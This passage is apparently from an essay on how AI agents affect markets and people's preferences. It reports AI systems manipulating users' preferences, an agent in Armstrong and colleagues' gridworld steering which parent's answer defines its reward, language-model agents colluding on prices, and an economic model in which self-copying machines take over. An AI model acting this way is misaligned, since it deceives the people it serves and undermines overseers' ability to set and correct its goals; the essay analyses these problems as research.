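The mistakes of real models are correlated. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose among eight products on a simulated shopping page. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. All three favoured the top row, and telling a model to ignore position made little difference. When another AI rewrote a product's description to appeal to these models, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. After an update,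 Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom. Newer models may have other biases, but an update can still change purchases for all of a model's users at the same time.

Delegating purchases does not have to distort prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an agent that always chooses the best combination of true quality and price. In this model, sellers gain nothing by making their products more eye-catching. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

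The worst case they mention is a 2023 model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. Its machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably identify the machines that copy themselves too quickly, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard proposes judging future outcomes by what people value when the agent decides. The agent would model each person as they are now, show this simulated person a possible future, and ask for a rating. Changing the real person later would not affect the rating.

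Judging the plans by the residents' current preferences distinguishes the earplugs from the advertisements. With earplugs, the residents would lose only $1 each, so that plan still scores 40. They would object to lost sleep at $5 each, even if they knew that advertisements would later make them accept it. The advertising plan therefore scores 100 − 150 − 30 = −80, and the agent rejects it.

The drawback is that people also change their minds for good reasons. Hibbard thinks it would be catastrophic for AI systems to keep serving our old values, and asks whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. His agent would therefore relearn people's values regularly, whether or not its current objective favours the change.

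Relearning a person's preferences may come too late. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, its best plan is to keep him one, and he will probably want more of the same when it relearns them. Carroll and colleagues also show that fixed preferences can give a system an incentive to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

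Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would allow preferences to change within limits. They argue that a system cannot avoid influencing the people who use it, and that some influence is desirable, such as public health campaigns that discourage smoking. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values, and another concerns how much the person would regret the whole process at the end. But regret is a weak test of manipulation, because someone an agent has thoroughly persuaded may regret nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation itself, so a designer would have to define it and decide how much to allow.

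### Signals from a world without the agent

Another fix is to score the agent on the prices and preferences that would have existed if it had never operated. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise the one people would have put there had they never switched it on.

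If the delivery agent used rents from a world without it, the $150 difference in rent would remain even if the agent made every street noisy. But a price from that world also leaves out any scarcity the agent causes. At the well, the price would stay at $2 a barrel no matter how many barrels the agent spoiled, so the agent should instead use the villagers' whole demand schedule from that world.

The more an agent changes the economy, the harder it is to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, after ten years of night deliveries, nobody could observe what rents would have been without them. A product that exists only because of the agent would have no price in an economy without the agent.

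For preferences, this method lets people change as they would have anyway, which avoids freezing their values. But it gives no credit for improvements beyond that, which are the main reason to use a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which people's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system's influence. In most of their examples, the system can obey this rule only by doing nothing. They also consider allowing influence only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, this rule also permits only inaction.

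### Uncertainty about what people value

An agent that is unsure what people value has a reason to ask them, as the delivery agent did about the residents' quiet hours. But if their answers determine what the agent will be scored on, the agent also has a reason to choose whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an agent could become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Only the career that a parent recommended would count. In one version, the mother always said banker and the father always said doctor. The agent knew this but still walked to the mother so that her answer would count. It earned 9.5, but could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the bank.

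In another version, both parents would have said doctor, so the agent asked neither. It calculated that staying uncertain gave it half of the banker's reward, or 4.9 after the penalty for one step. Under the parents' real view, it got −0.1 when it could have got 0.9.

The researchers avoided these problems by defining the right career as the one the mother would name if asked, whether or not the agent asked her. The agent then had to discover a fact it could not change. A designer could similarly define a resident's valuation as what the resident would pay after hearing an accurate description of the noise, but before the agent has tried to persuade them.

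This requires precise definitions in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as persuasion. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent can almost certainly manipulate a learning process that people can modify while it runs.

### Limits on market share

A limit on market share makes it harder for one agent to control prices, but it can also waste resources and do more damage than the market power it prevents. If the agent at the well may buy only one barrel, the price stays near $2 and the water is worth $87 in total. Without a limit, the agent would buy two barrels and the water would be worth $94 in total.

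The limit on market share also has to apply to whoever makes the decisions. Two refinery agents drove the price of permits to zero although they belonged to separate firms, and language models can collude on prices too. A thousand shops that use the same model may behave like one large buyer even if each has a tiny share of the market. Regulators would then have to limit the share of purchases that any one model controls, which would prevent some customers from using the best model.

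Market share is a poor measure of an agent's influence over norms and preferences. An assistant with a single user has almost no effect on prices, but it may talk to that person every day and have learned what persuades them.
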